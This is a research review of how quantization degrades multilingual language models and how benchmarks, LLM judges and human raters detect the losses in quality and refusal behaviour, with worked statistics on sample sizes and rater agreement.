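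In an invented example, people compare 100 pairs of answers from a compressed model and the original. In 20 pairs, the compressed model's answer sounds translated, and people always prefer the original model's. They split evenly on the other 80, so the compressed model's win rate is 40%, which is 20% below an even 50%. If a judge agrees with people on those 80 but prefers the translated-sounding answer in 8 of the 20, the win rate is 48%, only 4% below even. If it prefers that answer in 12 of the 20, the win rate is 52% and compression looks like an improvement. Unlike random mistakes, a systematic preference can push the win rate past 50%.

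Compression may cause this drift. In Nwogo and colleagues' small study, Nigerian Pidgin speakers found that 4-bit answers often sounded translated. In the 2024 study, however, GPT-4's estimate of the Japanese loss on the internal prompts nearly matched the human raters', so there is no sign that translationese bias hid the loss. The bias seems more likely to matter in low-resource languages, which that study's human evaluation did not include.

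### Training a judge to ignore translationese

DIBJudge processes each text through two branches. One branch learns the features that indicate translationese, and the other learns what the judge needs to assess the answer. Training minimizes

total loss = judging error + β × information kept + γ × error in detecting bias features + λ × overlap between branches

The "information kept" term discourages the judging branch from storing unnecessary details. The next term trains the bias branch to recognize predictability and closeness to English, and the last penalizes correlations between the two branches. The weights β, γ and λ set how much each term matters. The judge uses only the judging branch to evaluate an answer.

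Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge reduced bias severity by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum. Zhang and colleagues say it helped most in low-resource languages, but their detailed results for texts with added errors show otherwise. On Belebele, severity fell from 7.4% to 1.2% in high-resource languages but only from 11.7% to 9.7% in low-resource ones. On Aya, severity rose slightly in Amharic.

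The training also made the judge more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter version chose the better answer 91.4% of the time on M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for mR3, an earlier judge based on the same model and training data. But M-RewardBench is a translation of an English test. On MM-Eval, which prioritizes text from native speakers, the scores were 87.5% and 85.3%. The method requires access to a model's weights, so developers can use it on open models but not on a judge such as GPT-4o.

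## Are losses of safety missed in the same way?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and compression can weaken those refusals. A developer can overlook the loss by testing refusals only in English when the damage is in Korean, or by testing in Korean with an LLM judge that rates unsafe answers as safe. Separate studies have found evidence of each problem, but nobody knows how much of the loss the two would hide together.

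### Refusals in English, Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, compressed three small models from 2024: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their tests included SafetyBench, a set of 11,434 multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour, which they ran only in English, and MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each language. The models answered each MultiJail request three times in their own words, in English, Korean and Arabic. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Refusals and answers with no unsafe content counted as safe.

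The table shows how far each score moved, in percentage points, when the researchers compressed the models to 4 bits.

| | SafetyBench, English | Safe answers, English | Safe answers, Korean | Safe answers, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, GPTQ | −0.5 | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 7B, AWQ | +0.1 | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | −41.8 | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | −0.6 | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
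| Qwen 2.5 7B, GPTQ | −2.3 | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AWQ | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |

The share of safe answers fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English in all six cases. The average change was −0.9 points in English, −5.7 in Korean and −6.5 in Arabic. At 8 bits, excluding one copy that stopped working, the averages were only −0.1, −1.1 and −1.5. Each figure is rough, since a 7-point drop on 315 requests is about two standard errors, but the pattern is consistent. A developer who tested the GPTQ copy of Qwen only in English would have seen almost no change in how often it answered safely.

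A multiple-choice test can also greatly overstate a loss of safety, as probably happened with Llama after GPTQ compression. Its SafetyBench score fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, while its share of safe answers in English fell by only 4.6 points. The researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and 34.7% is close to the score expected from guessing on a three-option question. But the compressed model still followed ordinary English instructions almost as well as the original. On AlpacaEval, its win rate against an older model fell from 66.8% to 65.8%. Compression had probably disrupted how it chose between option letters.

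### Unsafe answers and invalid ones

Al Hakim and colleagues' safe-answer rate counts invalid answers as failures, so it can fall without any increase in harmful answers. The judge labelled an answer invalid if it was irrelevant or didn't form a natural sentence. Separating invalid answers from harmful ones changes the results considerably. The next table gives the figures before and after compression with GPTQ.

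| | Unsafe answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 6.9% → 6.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Gemma, Korean | 40.8% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.1% |
| Gemma, Arabic | 30.3% → 28.9% | 12.4% → 14.9% |
| Llama, English | 16.0% → 19.2% | 0.3% → 1.6% |
| Llama, Korean | 26.3% → 20.5% | 58.1% → 72.2% |
| Llama, Arabic | 21.4% → 15.2% | 46.0% → 68.8% |
| Qwen, English | 12.5% → 12.7% | 0.3% → 0.2% |
| Qwen, Korean | 10.5% → 13.7% | 7.9% → 11.5% |
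| Qwen, Arabic | 11.3% → 14.4% | 7.2% → 13.2% |

After compression, Llama gave fewer harmful answers in Korean and Arabic because more of its answers were unusable. This is mainly a loss of quality, but it lowers the safe-answer rate and so looks like a loss of safety. Llama may also have become less likely to refuse harmful requests. The unsafe share of its valid answers rose from 63% to 75% in Korean and from 40% to 50% in Arabic, although the requests that still got valid answers may not be representative.

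Across all six 4-bit copies, unsafe answers rose by an average of 0.5 points in English and 0.7 in Korean, and fell by 2.0 in Arabic. Excluding Llama, they fell by 0.4 points in English and rose by 3.5 in Korean and 1.1 in Arabic. The evidence that compression produces more harmful answers outside English is therefore much weaker than the safe-answer rates suggest. It comes mostly from Gemma in Korean and Qwen in both languages.

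Scoring meaningless text can badly distort a safety test. SmoothQuant did not work with Gemma, and the quantized model wrote only irrelevant or garbled answers. On MultiJail, the judge classified nearly all of them as invalid and none as unsafe. But two English tests, which used other models to detect harmful answers, recorded a harmful response to 100% of requests, the highest rate in the study.

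Al Hakim and colleagues report no human check of Gemini's labels, so the Korean and Arabic figures depend on how well Gemini reads those languages. The results also can't separate the effect of script from that of distance to English, because Korean and Arabic differ from English in both. A separate test of social bias included Turkish, which is distant from English but uses the Latin script. On questions with a clear answer, AWQ lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.9 points in Turkish, compared with 2.2 in English, 2.4 in Spanish and 3.8 in Dutch. The other two models showed no gap of that size.

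### Stable quality scores and lost refusals

Quality scores can miss a loss of safety even in English. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six models, none larger than about 7 billion weights, with their original or least compressed versions. Kadadekar looked for copies whose quality had improved, or had fallen by no more than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points.

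Nine copies met this definition, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ but none in the GGUF format at 4 bits or more. Refusal rates for the nine fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 68.2 points in refusals but gained 8.5 points on BERTScore, the text-similarity metric. As measured by an LLM judge, the largest losses were somewhat smaller, at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

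All the prompts were in English, so neither an unfamiliar script nor a judge's poor grasp of the language can explain these results. A model can still write good answers to ordinary questions while answering harmful requests it used to refuse. The largest losses were in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 12 to 16 points under the same two methods, so the problem may be smaller in large models, but Kadadekar did not test any.

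### Why models refuse less in some languages

Many models are less likely to refuse in low-resource languages even before compression. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used machine translation to give three models of 7 to 9 billion weights the same requests in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

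A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because nothing in its internal activations marks the request as harmful, or because that information is present but doesn't lead to a refusal. To find out which, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful and for harmless requests in the high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, which they used to score each new request:

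harmfulness score = h · v

The score is computed from h, the model's activation at the end of the request. In most low-resource languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the activation usually still contained information that distinguished the two. But harmful requests scored lower than they did in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models normally refuse. Artificially raising the score restored many of the missing refusals.

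Weak scores are only part of the explanation. The researchers built a correction that raised the score only when a classifier labelled the request harmful, and tuned it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. But in about two thirds of the cases where Qwen still answered a harmful request, the classifier had correctly labelled it harmful and raising the score had not been enough.

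These refusal rates follow resource level more closely than script. The models refused 89% of harmful requests in Russian and 88% in Polish, which are related languages with different scripts, and both are high-resource by the researchers' definition. Among the low-resource languages, the rates were 49% in Swahili and 44% in Yoruba, which use Latin script, and 50% in Khmer, 50% in Sinhala, 42% in Burmese and 29% in Amharic, which use other scripts.

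Safety can also differ widely between languages that all use the Latin script. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of harmful requests in English, 2.3% in Polish and 34.6% in Latvian. The gap was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter version, at 3.3% in English and 5.6% in Latvian. The researchers also took a copy of the larger model that no longer refused and retrained it on English refusals alone. Its rate of unsafe answers fell to 0.05% in English but was still 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 of the study's languages lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%.

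Compression could also reduce refusals more in languages where harmful requests get low harmfulness scores, although Aziz and colleagues did not test compressed models. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above a threshold, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If harmful requests average 2 above the threshold in English and 0.5 above it in another language, the model refuses 97.7% of them in English and 69.1% in the other language. If compression then lowers every score by 0.3, refusals fall by 2.2 percentage points in English and 11.2 in the other language.

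This can't fully explain what happened to Qwen under GPTQ. Before compression, its safe-answer rates were 87% in English and 81% in both Korean and Arabic. On the same assumptions, a uniform shift large enough to cause the Korean and Arabic losses would have lowered the English rate by 5 to 7 points, but it fell by only 0.1, so compression must have done more damage in Korean and Arabic. English calibration text is a plausible reason, since Al Hakim and colleagues kept each method's original calibration data, which for GPTQ is English web text. AWQ, which is less sensitive to the calibration language, did less harm to Qwen and Llama in Korean and Arabic.

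### Critical weight protection

Al Hakim and colleagues propose storing the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounding only the rest. They call this critical weight protection. To choose the weights, they estimate how sensitive the model's errors are to each one, using the average squared gradient over 128 examples. The safety score of a weight is

safety score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary requests

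They calculate a fairness score in a similar way, using pairs of sentences with and without a stereotype, and add it to the safety score. With β set to 1, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 0.5 and a general sensitivity of 0.2 gets a safety score of 0.3. A weight with a safety sensitivity of 0.6 and a general sensitivity of 0.7 gets −0.1, so it is more likely to be rounded even though it matters more for safety. In the main experiment, they kept the highest-scoring 60% of weights at 16 bits and compressed the rest with AWQ.

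The table shows the share of safe answers on MultiJail.

| | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

English examples determined which weights to protect, so the gains in Korean and Arabic suggest that the languages share some of the weights that matter for refusals. But preserving the original model's behaviour can't fully explain Llama's gains, because the original gave safe answers to only 31.9% of the Arabic requests. Under plain AWQ, 63.8% of Llama's Arabic answers were invalid, compared with at most 10.9% with protection, so most of the improvement came from answers becoming valid.

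The original Llama's figures may be unusually low. Using different prompts and settings, Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refused 79.7% of harmful requests in Arabic. The way Al Hakim and colleagues ran Llama may have produced invalid answers that had little to do with compression.

The method also gives up much of the benefit of 4-bit storage. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight. That is more than an 8-bit copy needs, and the 8-bit copies had lost little safety. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. Llama still refused more harmful requests than the original at that level, but the researchers tested this only in English. They also didn't check whether the protected models refused harmless requests in Korean or Arabic, which matters because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safe-answer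 rate.

### Where safety judges and people disagree

A test in the right language still depends on who or what scores the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that government AI safety bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia ran through an international network. They gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People fluent in the language then labelled the same answers.

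| Language | Script | Judge and human labels that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Chinese | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Arabic | 8.9% |
| French | Latin | 8.3% |
| Korean | Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Kiswahili, Malay | Latin | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | Chinese | 5% or less |

Script fits this ranking better than resource level does. Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili (Swahili), yet the judge disagreed with people much more often in Japanese. But different teams labelled the languages, often with only one or two people each, so some of the differences may come from how strict each team was. Cantonese is also hard to compare because its team left out the prompts that try to get around safeguards, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them.

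Some disagreements did not involve the judge accepting a harmful answer. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable, so the 8.3% for French probably includes disputes over whether an answer was a refusal. The Farsi team found that the judge often missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer, but Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation.

The Japanese team published enough detail to separate the two kinds of disagreement on one set of 400 prompts. People rejected 81 of the first model's answers, and the judge rejected 41 of those, so s was 0.51. People rejected 30 of the second model's answers, and the judge rejected 11 of those, so s was 0.37. The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so f was zero for both models. If compression raised the true share of unacceptable answers by ten points, the judge's labels would show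 a rise of about five points for the first model and four for the second. The gap between the two models' rejection rates also shrank, from 12.8 points in the human labels to 7.5 in the judge's.

Even those figures may overstate how well the judge did, because the Japanese annotators could see its verdicts before they gave their own. The team also found that 62% of outputs on this set, apparently from one of the models, were in English, so not all of the judge's mistakes were failures to understand Japanese.

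The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead. The judge made the same kind of mistake in English, mostly on questions about privacy.

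These mistakes hid a difference between the English and Farsi answers. On 21 prompts, people accepted the English answer but not the Farsi one, usually because the Farsi answer was safe overall but included an unsafe detail. The judge reportedly accepted all 21 Farsi answers.

The exercise measured the safety of two models at one point in time and did not compare either model with an altered copy. Most of its results come from a single run. People found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, with the other languages generally within 10 to 15 points of English. English was not always the safest language and did worse than other languages on privacy.

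Different automatic judges can also give very different refusal rates for the same answers. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their main judge and repeated the scoring with two models built to detect unsafe content. For Llama's answers to harmful requests, the three judges gave refusal rates of 92.7%, 93.0% and 97.2% in English, but 50.5%, 57.5% and 95.6% in Korean. Human annotators, helped by machine translation, checked GPT-4o-mini only in the six low-resource languages, which don't include Korean, so it is unclear which Korean figure is most accurate. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of 600 answers. Most of its errors made the models look safer than they were, since 32 of the 146 answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals.

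A judge that tends to rate answers with warnings as safe would be especially misleading if compression turned firm refusals into warnings followed by help. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 10 with no warning. Its compressed copy refuses 70, answers 10 with no warning, and answers 20 after a warning, so unsafe answers triple from 10 to 30. A judge that catches every unsafe answer with no warning, but only a quarter of those with one, would report a rise from 10 to 15.

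Kadadekar's results suggest that compression can cause this kind of change. Copies that lost more refusals tended to open their refusals in more varied ways and to write longer text that resembled a refusal. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was stricter than the first about harmful content with a disclaimer, but it still confirmed the losses in all nine copies that had lost refusals while keeping their quality scores. In English, at least, the losses were large enough for both judges to detect.

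## How far can human ratings serve as the standard?

When people and a metric disagree, researchers usually trust the people. WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, bases its official ranking on human ratings and uses automatic scores only for systems that nobody rated, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). Native speakers catch faults that metrics and LLM judges miss. But they disagree with one another often enough to hide a moderate loss in quality, and how researchers ask the question can change the size of the loss they find.

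### What raters notice

In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from 16 models in ten languages on a seven-point scale. The best and worst models were 2.1 points apart on naturalness, and 1.8 apart on coherence and on instruction following. In a separate task, summaries often sounded unnatural because models wrote in the wrong dialect or left quotations untranslated.

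People and LLM judges can disagree completely about whether an answer is readable. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had both GPT-4 and native speakers of ten Indian languages score the same answers from 30 models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's 20 answers in Odia, the human average was 0 out of 5 and GPT-4's was 4.6. In Hindi, the averages were 4.5 and 4.8.

LLM judges newer than GPT-4 have made a similar mistake in Arabic. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four LLMs with the human raters from WMT's 2025 competition. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. The instructions were to give such translations zero. The raters did, but the LLMs gave them high scores because the meaning was right. If compression made a model drift from Egyptian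 into standard Arabic, Egyptian raters would notice, but these LLMs' scores probably would not show it.

### What raters miss

Readers have more trouble detecting a false statement in good prose. Nguyen and Zang, who studied misread text, reserve the highest level of their severity scale for errors that read perfectly but are false. Their readers could compare each text with a correct version, which someone rating a chatbot's answer usually can't do. In Watts and colleagues' study, raters found made-up facts tricky to identify and had to search online. When both answers in a pair contained made-up facts, the raters chose a winner 53% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. Choosing the less misleading answer is reasonable, but the resulting win rate doesn't show how often both answers contained made-up facts.

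The raters also tended to prefer longer answers, slightly more than GPT-4 did. After reading some examples, Watts and colleagues concluded that people liked good formatting, colloquial language and illustrations too. These can be merits, but the preference for length could raise the ratings of a compressed model that has started to ramble.

Professional annotators also miss errors. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which people marked 0.5 errors per passage on their own and 1.6 when they started from an AI system's suggestions. Some of the extra marks may be suggestions they accepted too readily. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators who revised earlier sets of error marks also found missed errors. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that fatigue lowers agreement on long documents, though they did not measure it.

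### How often raters agree

Three native speakers rated each item in Watts and colleagues' study. The table shows agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance.

| | Between raters | Between raters and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| – cultural prompts | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| – other prompts | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring one answer | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| – cultural prompts | 0.47 | 0.24 |
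| – other prompts | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The raters agreed with each other about which of two answers was better 70% of the time, and with GPT-4 69% of the time. This comparison favors GPT-4, because the researchers compared it with the raters' combined verdict, which is less noisy than any one rater's. Suppose the judge and each rater pick the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two raters will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A majority of three raters will be right 90% of the time, and the judge will agree with that majority 74% of the time. So a judge no better than a single rater would appear to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

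People agreed with one another about equally well in all ten languages when scoring single answers. GPT-4's low agreement with them in Bengali and Odia therefore suggests a weakness in GPT-4 as a judge.

Non-Latin scripts do not seem to make raters disagree more. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports how closely people agreed when marking errors in translations, along with figures for earlier WMT ratings in German.

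| Translation | Script of the translation | Agreement (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Chinese | 0.54 |
| English to Russian | Cyrillic | 0.46 |
| Russian to English | Latin | 0.34 |
| Chinese to English | Latin | 0.26 |
| Chinese to Hindi | Devanagari | 0.26 |
| English to German, 2021 | Latin | 0.23 |
| English to German, 2020 | Latin | 0.21 |

The German figures come from a different project, and the paper attributes its own higher figures to a two-round annotation process. Figures from different papers are also hard to compare because they depend on the choice of statistic. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives 0.58 for English-to-German ratings by the same WMT team.

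Almaghout and colleagues had professional annotators mark errors in translations for 70 language pairs, with two people rating each passage. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (disagreement on the same item / disagreement between any two ratings)

Both disagreements are average squared differences. Researchers commonly treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, and nearly all the language pairs fell below it. The exceptions included Russian to English and Chinese to English. Agreement was close to zero or negative from English into Hindi and Thai. Maasai, which uses the Latin script, also had very low agreement in the WMT data.

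Agreement was particularly low for translations between two languages other than English. Almaghout and colleagues link this to a lack of resources, but also mention the annotators' training and their knowledge of the source language. Either of these seems a likelier cause, because the 32 pairs combine only German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which all have plenty of text.

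Alpha can be low even when raters are careful, because it also depends on how much the translations vary in quality. Suppose two raters' scores for the same translation have an average squared difference of 100. If the translations vary widely and the average squared difference between any two ratings is 1,000, alpha is 0.9. If the translations are similar in quality and the average squared difference between any two ratings is 200, alpha is 0.5. A model and its compressed copy usually write answers of similar quality, so even careful raters may have a low alpha when comparing them. In Egyptian Arabic, where many translations scored zero, alpha was above 0.90.

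Raters agree least about some of the faults that automatic metrics omit, although people can tell that a text sounds wrong without agreeing on where. Almaghout and colleagues measured how closely two annotators' error marks matched, with 1 meaning identical marks. The score was 0.29 for mistranslations, 0.13 for awkward style and 0.05 for the wrong register, such as an overly familiar pronoun. The LLMs matched the annotators even less often on style and register.

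### How the protocol changes the apparent loss

Suppose two raters read the same ten pairs of answers and have identical opinions. They prefer the original model's answer in seven pairs, but only one of those differences is large enough to matter. In the other three, they think the compressed model's answer is very slightly better. One rater has to choose a winner in each pair, and the other scores every answer from one to five. The table also shows what would happen if the first rater could declare ties.

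| Protocol | Result | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Compressed model wins 3 of 10 | 40% |
| Choice with ties allowed | 9 ties and 1 loss, a win rate of 45% | 10% |
| Five-point scale | Average falls from 4.0 to 3.9 | 2.5% |

A forced choice can also hide a loss. If the compressed model's answer is slightly better in five pairs, slightly worse in four and useless in one, its win rate is 50%. On the five-point scale, the useless answer might score 1 instead of 4, which would lower the average from 4.0 to 3.7. The 2024 quantization study discouraged ties, so its win rates could overstate or understate the loss.

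The number of raters per pair also matters, because random human errors shrink the measured loss just as a weak judge's errors do. Suppose careful readers would prefer the compressed model's answer in 40% of pairs, a loss of 20 percentage points. If each rater identifies the better answer 80% of the time, a single rater per pair will give a win rate of 44%, a loss of only 12 points. A majority vote of three raters will show a loss of about 16 points.

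Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. Annotators mark each faulty passage, choose a category such as mistranslation or register, and label the error minor or major. The standard scoring deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 0.1 for a punctuation error. A translation with one major and two minor errors loses 7 points, but it would lose only 3 if a second annotator labeled the major error minor.

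In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method, raters mark minor and major errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. The marks and the scores can conflict. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), two groups rated German translations. One group's error marks added up to twice the penalty of the other's (2.2 points against 1.1), yet its average score was higher (84.5 against 81.8).

Showing translations side by side also changes the results. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to rate Japanese translations from nine machine systems and a human translator. When the raters saw three translations at a time instead of one, the human translator rose from fifth place to third, and the gap between the strongest and weakest machine systems shrank from 22.4 points to 18.7. The average disagreement between raters also fell from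 20.0 points to 17.0, and the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54.

### Who the raters are

Some raters are stricter than others. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), trained professionals' average MQM scores varied by up to 20% around the mean for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English. If a strict rater scored the original model and a lenient one scored the compressed copy, their difference in strictness could hide a real loss. The same person should therefore rate both.

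In Zouhar and colleagues' results, with three translations on the screen, two raters differed by 17.0 points on the same translation, while one rater scoring it twice differed by 10.5. If these differences follow a normal distribution, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss would require about 340 passages if the same rater scored both versions, and about 890 if different raters did.

Most studies recruit bilingual raters. Almaghout and colleagues' annotators had to be fluent in the source language, and the raters in the 2024 study were fluent in English. People who read English every day may accept English-like phrasing in Japanese or Korean that other native speakers would find odd. If compression makes such phrasing more common, a bilingual panel could underestimate the loss of quality. This is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require bilingual and monolingual readers to rate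 the same answers. Watts and colleagues recruited native speakers through a company that focuses on rural and marginalized communities, but did not record how well they knew English.

Some languages also have very few raters. Almaghout and colleagues used 22 annotators for English to Italian, but only 5 for Korean, 4 for Russian and 3 for Thai. More annotators did not guarantee agreement, as the results from the 11 Hindi annotators showed. On a panel of three, one person's habits can noticeably shift the average. With a single rater, as in the study of romanized Indian languages, nobody can measure disagreement.

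### A strong judge or a small panel

A strong LLM judge can be more consistent than a small panel of human raters. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an LLM evaluator that detected translation errors as well as experts did, and ranked translations better than raters with less expertise, at about a twentieth of the cost of experts. In Almaghout and colleagues' MQM data, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators significantly more than they agreed with each other in 25 of 70 language pairs, and significantly less in 7. Gemini and Qwen3.5 also did better than the human raters on this measure for WMT's Japanese translations.

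A judge can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other by making fewer random mistakes. If the judge is right 90% of the time and each rater is right 70% of the time, two raters agree 58% of the time, while the judge and a rater agree 66% of the time. Judges can also expose bad ratings. In Hindi and Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one round of human annotation than with the other, which suggests that one round was faulty. But Gemini and the annotators in one round could also have missed the same problems.

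A judge can be consistently wrong, as the LLMs were when they gave high scores to the wrong variety of Arabic. Agreement with human ratings proves little when those ratings are poor, and Almaghout and colleagues warn against replacing people on that basis. Gemini's advantage also depended on the protocol. With ESA, people agreed with each other significantly more than with Gemini in 20 of 44 combinations of language pair and subject area, and significantly less in 8. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* adds that automatic judging is most tempting in low-resource languages, where experts are scarce, even though automatic judges are especially inconsistent there.

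Averaging many judgments makes an LLM judge more reliable, but mainly when the models differ clearly. In the WMT25 study by Kocmi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 ranked 95% of model pairs in the same order as the human raters, but agreed with them on only 57% of comparisons between individual answers, counting ties. The 16 models ranged from weak to excellent, so GPT-4.1 would probably match human rankings less often when comparing models with their compressed copies.

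## How can degradation be measured better?

A team deciding whether a compressed model is good enough for people who write in Japanese, Telugu and Arabic needs benchmarks, LLM judges and human raters, because each misses some kinds of loss. The team can run the automated checks first and pay for human ratings only if those checks find no obvious damage.

### Compare the two versions question by question

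The team should give both versions of the model the same questions, run them in the same software and keep every answer. It can then use a one-sided McNemar test in each language to look for a net loss in whatever the benchmark measures. This takes almost no extra work because both versions have to answer the questions anyway. Kübler and colleagues consider a model with 50% accuracy where 10% of answers flip between right and wrong. They calculate that treating the two scores as separate samples would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, and that making up for this would take five times as many questions.

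Since a non-significant result doesn't establish that the copy is as good as the original, Singh recommends that developers declare in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and test against it. For a team that only wants to rule out a larger loss, the lower end of the 90% interval for the change in accuracy has to lie above −m, where m is the margin. If the two versions are in truth equally accurate, an 80% chance of passing requires

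n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / m²

Compression typically flips 14% of answers on MMLU, so ruling out a loss larger than two points takes 2,164 questions, and ruling out a loss larger than one point takes 8,656. (Singh's tables apply this formula to a stricter test that also rules out a gain larger than the same margin, but the formula gives that test only about a 60% chance of succeeding.) Singh found that 7.7% of answers flipped on the English test that MGSM comes from. At that rate, MGSM's 250 problems per language could only rule out a loss larger than about 4.4 points.

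Hardly anyone meets this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a margin set in advance or item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on.

Each language needs its own result, because a six-point loss in Telugu alone becomes two points in a three-language average. But three separate tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a threshold of 1.7% in each language lowers that chance to about 5%.

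### Use hard prompts written in the language

No statistical method can detect degradation that doesn't show up in the answers to the test prompts. The prompts should require answers several paragraphs long and resemble real requests, such as a letter of condolence in Japanese, advice on a local matter in Telugu, or a message in Egyptian rather than standard Arabic. These can expose faults of register, dialect and idiom. The team also needs to include harmful requests in each language, and should count unsafe and unusable answers separately.

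The team can start with published sets, such as MultiLoKo's locally written questions and the prompts from the PARIKSHA study, which covers Telugu. It should first check that the original model doesn't already get nearly everything right, and that the questions haven't been public long enough to have entered the model's training data. Writing new prompts takes longer. If a native speaker writes ten an hour, 200 prompts take 20 hours per language.

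The 2024 quantization study gives reasonably good evidence for using hard prompts. The case for native prompts is plausible but untested on compressed models.

Teams can save some computing time by dropping benchmark questions that almost never flip. Kübler and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro by nearly half this way and kept most of the questions that flipped. The shortened test no longer gives a meaningful accuracy figure, but it detects a difference about as well as the full test. A question that is easy in English may be borderline in Telugu, so teams have to select questions using results from each language.

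### Decide how many ratings to buy

Before paying raters, the team should work out how small a loss it wants to detect. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard formula, which for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / d²

Here d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. A win-or-lose outcome near 50% has a variance of 0.25, so the formula reduces to n = 1.96 / d². For a win rate of 42%, d is 0.08 and the team needs about 306 decisive pairs, meaning pairs in which the rater prefers one answer. The team needs 784 pairs for a win rate of 45% and 4,900 for 48%. At three minutes a pair, raters would spend 15 hours reading in each language for a win rate of 42% and 245 hours for 48%.

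If raters call a fifth of the pairs ties, the team has to show them 383 pairs to get 306 decisive ones. Using the stricter 1.7% threshold for three languages raises the number of decisive pairs needed from 306 to about 410. Testing only for losses, at the 5% level, lowers it from 306 to about 242.

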